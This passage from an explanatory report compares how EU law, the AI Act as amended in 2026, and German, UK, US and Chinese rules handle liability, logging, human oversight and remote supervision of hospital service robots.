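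Records may also be deleted before the visitor brings a claim. The visitor normally has three years to do so after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the duty to keep safety-decision data lasts only one year. Someone hurt in March 2027 who goes to a lawyer in April 2028 could find that the manufacturer has lawfully deleted the most useful records. The hospital can prevent this by saving the records after any injury. It should be able to access much of the data itself, because the EU's Data Act has required since 12 September 2026 that new connected products be designed to give users access to the data the products generate.

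The directive also covers defective products, not careless staff. If the robot worked as it should and the supervisor was watching television, the visitor would have to sue the hospital under national law, which would also determine the visitor's rights to evidence. Complying with regulation does not protect a manufacturer from liability. Sidley's *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption*, on surgical robots, notes that an AI component may give rise to a strict liability claim even if the product complied with the AI Act and medical device law.

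### When does the AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires more than machinery law does on logs and oversight, but its strict duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. It divides those duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer. VDE's *Obligations for deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quotes the definition of a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its authority. Here, that would be the hospital.

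Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, for at least six months according to *ComplianceAtlas* (2026). Article 26 requires the deployer, among other duties, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026).

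Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closer than any other provision in EU law to requiring that the person responsible for a robot also has the authority and ability to supervise it. A hospital that named a supervisor but gave them no training and no view of the floor where the robot works would breach the article, however good the robot was.

The logging duty is vaguer, because Article 12 lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. *ComplianceAtlas* flags a log that lacks an operator's identity, a timestamp or a link to the software version. An accident investigator would want all three, but a robot maker could dispute some of these flags. *ComplianceAtlas* also checks whether a person can disregard, override and reverse the system's output within the time available. Reversal makes sense for a refused loan, but a supervisor can't undo a robot's contact with someone's foot by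 backing the robot up.

A log can also satisfy Article 12 but be useless for showing compliance with Article 14. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can't support a finding about oversight unless a reader can tell what its entries mean and how they relate. Suppose the delivery robot's log contains "teleoperation" and "0.6 m/s" but doesn't connect the speed to a command or the command to a person. The robot has recorded events automatically, but nobody can tell whether the supervisor had a chance to prevent the injury. The paper treats even a well-structured log only as evidence of oversight, never as fulfilling the duty itself.

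### Is the delivery robot high-risk?

The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) sets out two conditions that a robot's AI must meet to be high-risk under the rules for machines. The AI must be a safety component, meaning that it exists to prevent harm or that its failure could endanger people. The machine must also belong to a category for which the Machinery Regulation requires assessment by an outside body, even if the manufacturer can avoid that assessment by following a harmonised standard. Those categories include self-evolving safety systems and protective devices that detect people. A robot's AI is therefore not high-risk under these rules just because the robot works in a hospital.

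| Version of the robot | Probably high-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner and fixed stop zones | No | No AI performs a safety function |
| Language model that reads delivery requests | No | It provides convenience, and fixed protection still stops the robot |
| Learned camera system that detects people and triggers the stop | Yes | A missed person could lead directly to injury |
| Learned model that steers, with a fixed safety filter behind it | Unclear | Depends on whether the model's failure could still endanger someone |

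People will probably argue about the last row, because safety filters reduce danger without removing it. The department currently believes, based on meetings with industry and other stakeholders, that relatively few machines meet the threshold. That may be right for today's machinery, but the exceptions would be robots that use learned perception and work close to people, which are the hardest to control.

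### What changed in July 2026

The EU amended the AI Act before most of its high-risk rules had taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. It postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as some biometric systems. For AI in regulated products, it postpones the high-risk rules from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in standards and in setting up national authorities.

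Until July, machinery was in Section A of the Act's first annex, so the high-risk rules would have applied to it directly. It is now in Section B, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply and the detailed requirements must come from the sector's own law. The European Commission must therefore add those requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the governments object. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

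The Commission's original proposal did not include a change to the Machinery Regulation, according to the UK department's memorandum. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, says the change was introduced at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

The delegated acts must reflect the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, including Articles 12 and 14, as well as Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Article 26 isn't on the list, and it no longer applies to machinery directly. A robot maker will therefore have to design for effective human oversight, but the AI Act will not require the hospital to assign a competent and properly supported person to supervise the robots. The omission makes some sense because the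 Machinery Regulation covers products, not how people use them, but it removes the one rule that directly addressed the hospital's decision to give one supervisor eight robots.

### Are workers in limbo?

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object that the amendment leaves a gap in safeguards until the new ones arrive. In their hypothetical example, a forklift's AI fails to brake for a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but afterwards no record can show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicated paperwork. They also warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could remove systems such as AI-supported braking from the high-risk category.

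*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the same change more calmly. Lawmakers say they aim to reorganise the duties, not eliminate them, and a manufacturer should no longer need two separate assessments for one machine. Until machinery standards for AI exist, the manufacturer can rely on standards written for the AI Act. But EUROGIP accepts that the real effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

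The high-risk rules had not yet applied to machinery, so "limbo" overstates the immediate loss. Workers lost a protection they were due to get in 2027. The postponement to 2028 also affects AI in other regulated products. Ståhl and Romani also go too far in saying that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific duties. Its rules on self-evolving systems may be limited, but they include the one-year record of safety decisions. If the forklift's AI counts as self-evolving, that record should exist.

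Their example still holds in one respect after this correction, because the driver and the safety representative still couldn't demand to see the record. They are also right about the uncertainty. Standards can show a manufacturer how to meet a requirement, but they can't create one. The loss of Article 26 is more than a reorganisation, at least for machines.

Whether the dispute matters in practice depends on the text of the delegated acts. Ståhl and Romani wrote in August 2026 that the Commission had started work on a proposal, but that nobody yet knew precisely how each requirement would carry over. EUROGIP's article from the same month refers only to future acts and cites no draft. The UK department expects that the Commission may leave out AI Act requirements where the Machinery Regulation already deals with the same risk. That would be harmless for emergency stops but a mistake for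 logging, because the Machinery Regulation's five-year history of software versions might look equivalent to the logs the AI Act requires but is not.

### Which rules cover which robot?

A hospital that buys its eight robots over two years could end up with several legal regimes in one corridor.

| When the robot goes on the market | Safety law | Product liability law |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 December 2026 | Machinery Directive of 2006 | Directive of 1985 |
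| 10 December 2026 to 19 January 2027 | Machinery Directive of 2006 | New directive, with disclosure and presumptions |
| From 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | New directive |
| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | Machinery Regulation, with added requirements for high-risk AI | New directive |

Which liability directive applies depends on when the robot was sold, not on when the accident happened. If a robot sold in November 2026 injures a visitor in 2030, the visitor generally has to rely on the 1985 directive and prove the defect without help from the new presumptions. The supervisor may also not know that robot 3 has to stop when the supervisory function is off, while robot 2 doesn't. A hospital would do well to require by contract that all eight robots meet the newer rules.

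### An audit of a hospital robot

In *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026) tried to turn the Act's duties into criteria that an auditor can check on a real machine. They studied a deployment of robots that clean ventilation systems in European hospitals. The robots rely on reinforcement learning, in which software learns how to move by trial and error, often in a simulator, and keeps the movements that earn a high score.

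Researchers converted duties such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale into audit criteria and working practices for each stage of a robot's life. They found that an audit that started early helped both compliance and the system itself. This is plausible because adding a log field or a stop command to a design costs much less than adding one to a finished fleet.

Lucaj and colleagues also found that existing audit methods are inadequate for such robots. Most were developed for software that learns from labelled examples, where an auditor can test the finished program on fresh data. A robot's evidence of compliance may come from a simulator, and good behaviour there doesn't guarantee safety in a real duct. The small test car, for example, ran faster than its commanded speed, although the simulated one didn't. Lucaj and colleagues also had to deal with a learned policy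 that nobody can read, and with responsibility spread over several organisations.

This is a single case, and mistakes in it have unusually mild consequences because there are no patients in a ventilation duct. It also involves the AI Act's duties as they stood while the law was changing, with no harmonised standards to test against. The criteria should still be useful to a robot maker preparing for 2028, when machinery law must contain most of the same requirements.

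An audit of the product cannot establish whether a robot should do a particular job on a particular ward. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a separate permission for each combination of robot, task and site, with a named person responsible. To earn a lasting permission at one level of autonomy, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours at the site and no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. The delivery robot asks for help six times an hour, or 2,400 times in 400 hours, so it would fail unless nearly all of those calls were excluded. Only interventions attributable to the robot's behaviour count, and somebody would have to decide whether that includes a call caused by a badly parked bed. Eide and Holt's company is developing the scheme, and they present the thresholds as proposals without empirical validation. The idea of a site-specific permission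 is still sound, and Annex III does not provide for one.

### Remote operators on the road

The Machinery Regulation doesn't cover motor vehicles, and several governments have written more specific rules for the people who watch driverless cars. Germany's road traffic law, amended in 2021, is the most useful model for the hospital. It requires a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can remotely switch off the vehicle's autonomous function and approve manoeuvres for it. The vehicle proposes a manoeuvre and gives the supervisor the information needed to judge it. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must put itself in a state of minimal risk. The law therefore permits the kind of remote assistance that section 3.2.4 leaves in doubt.

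German law also has better rules on records. After an accident, a near miss or an intervention by the technical supervisor, the keeper of a driverless vehicle must store data that include commands sent from outside the vehicle and which safety systems were on or off. Someone with a legal claim arising from an accident can ask the keeper for the data needed to pursue it. A pedestrian hit by a driverless shuttle in Germany therefore has a clearer right to the evidence than a patient hit by a delivery robot in a German hospital.

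The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places responsibility mainly on organisations. A vehicle that travels with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The company behind the self-driving system is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act also provides for official inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. Nobody does this for service robots. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027.

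California requires companies that test driverless cars to maintain a communication link with a remote operator and to train those operators. Since July 2026, state law has also required a way for emergency responders at the scene to speak to a remote operator, and police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a car with no driver breaks a traffic rule. A similar way to reach an operator would help a ward sister when a robot blocks the resuscitation room.

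### Service robots outside the EU

For machines other than vehicles, the law in Northern Ireland differs from that in Great Britain. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland under the post-Brexit arrangements. Great Britain still uses its 2008 regulations, which the government intends to update in line with the EU's, and continues to recognise machines that meet the EU requirements. A hospital in Birmingham may well get the same robot as one in Belfast, but only the Belfast hospital can cite section 3.2.4.

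The United States has no general federal law for service robots that corresponds to Annex III. The Food and Drug Administration regulates robots that count as medical devices, but a machine that carries linen normally doesn't count as one. The federal workplace-safety agency has no standard specific to robots and relies on general duties that protect employees, not patients. Manufacturers can seek certification to UL 3300, a voluntary standard for service robots. Several states have laws on pavement delivery robots, beginning with Virginia in 2017. An injured American visitor has one advantage, because pre-trial discovery gives lawyers broad power to demand documents and data. Even so, the families in the Tesla case needed a forensic expert to recover data that the company thought it didn't have.

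China also relies on general product law for most service robots, and its civil code makes producers liable for harm caused by defects. Its national safety standard for personal care robots follows the 2014 version of ISO 13482. The standard is recommended, so a manufacturer can generally sell a robot without following it unless a contract or another rule makes it binding.
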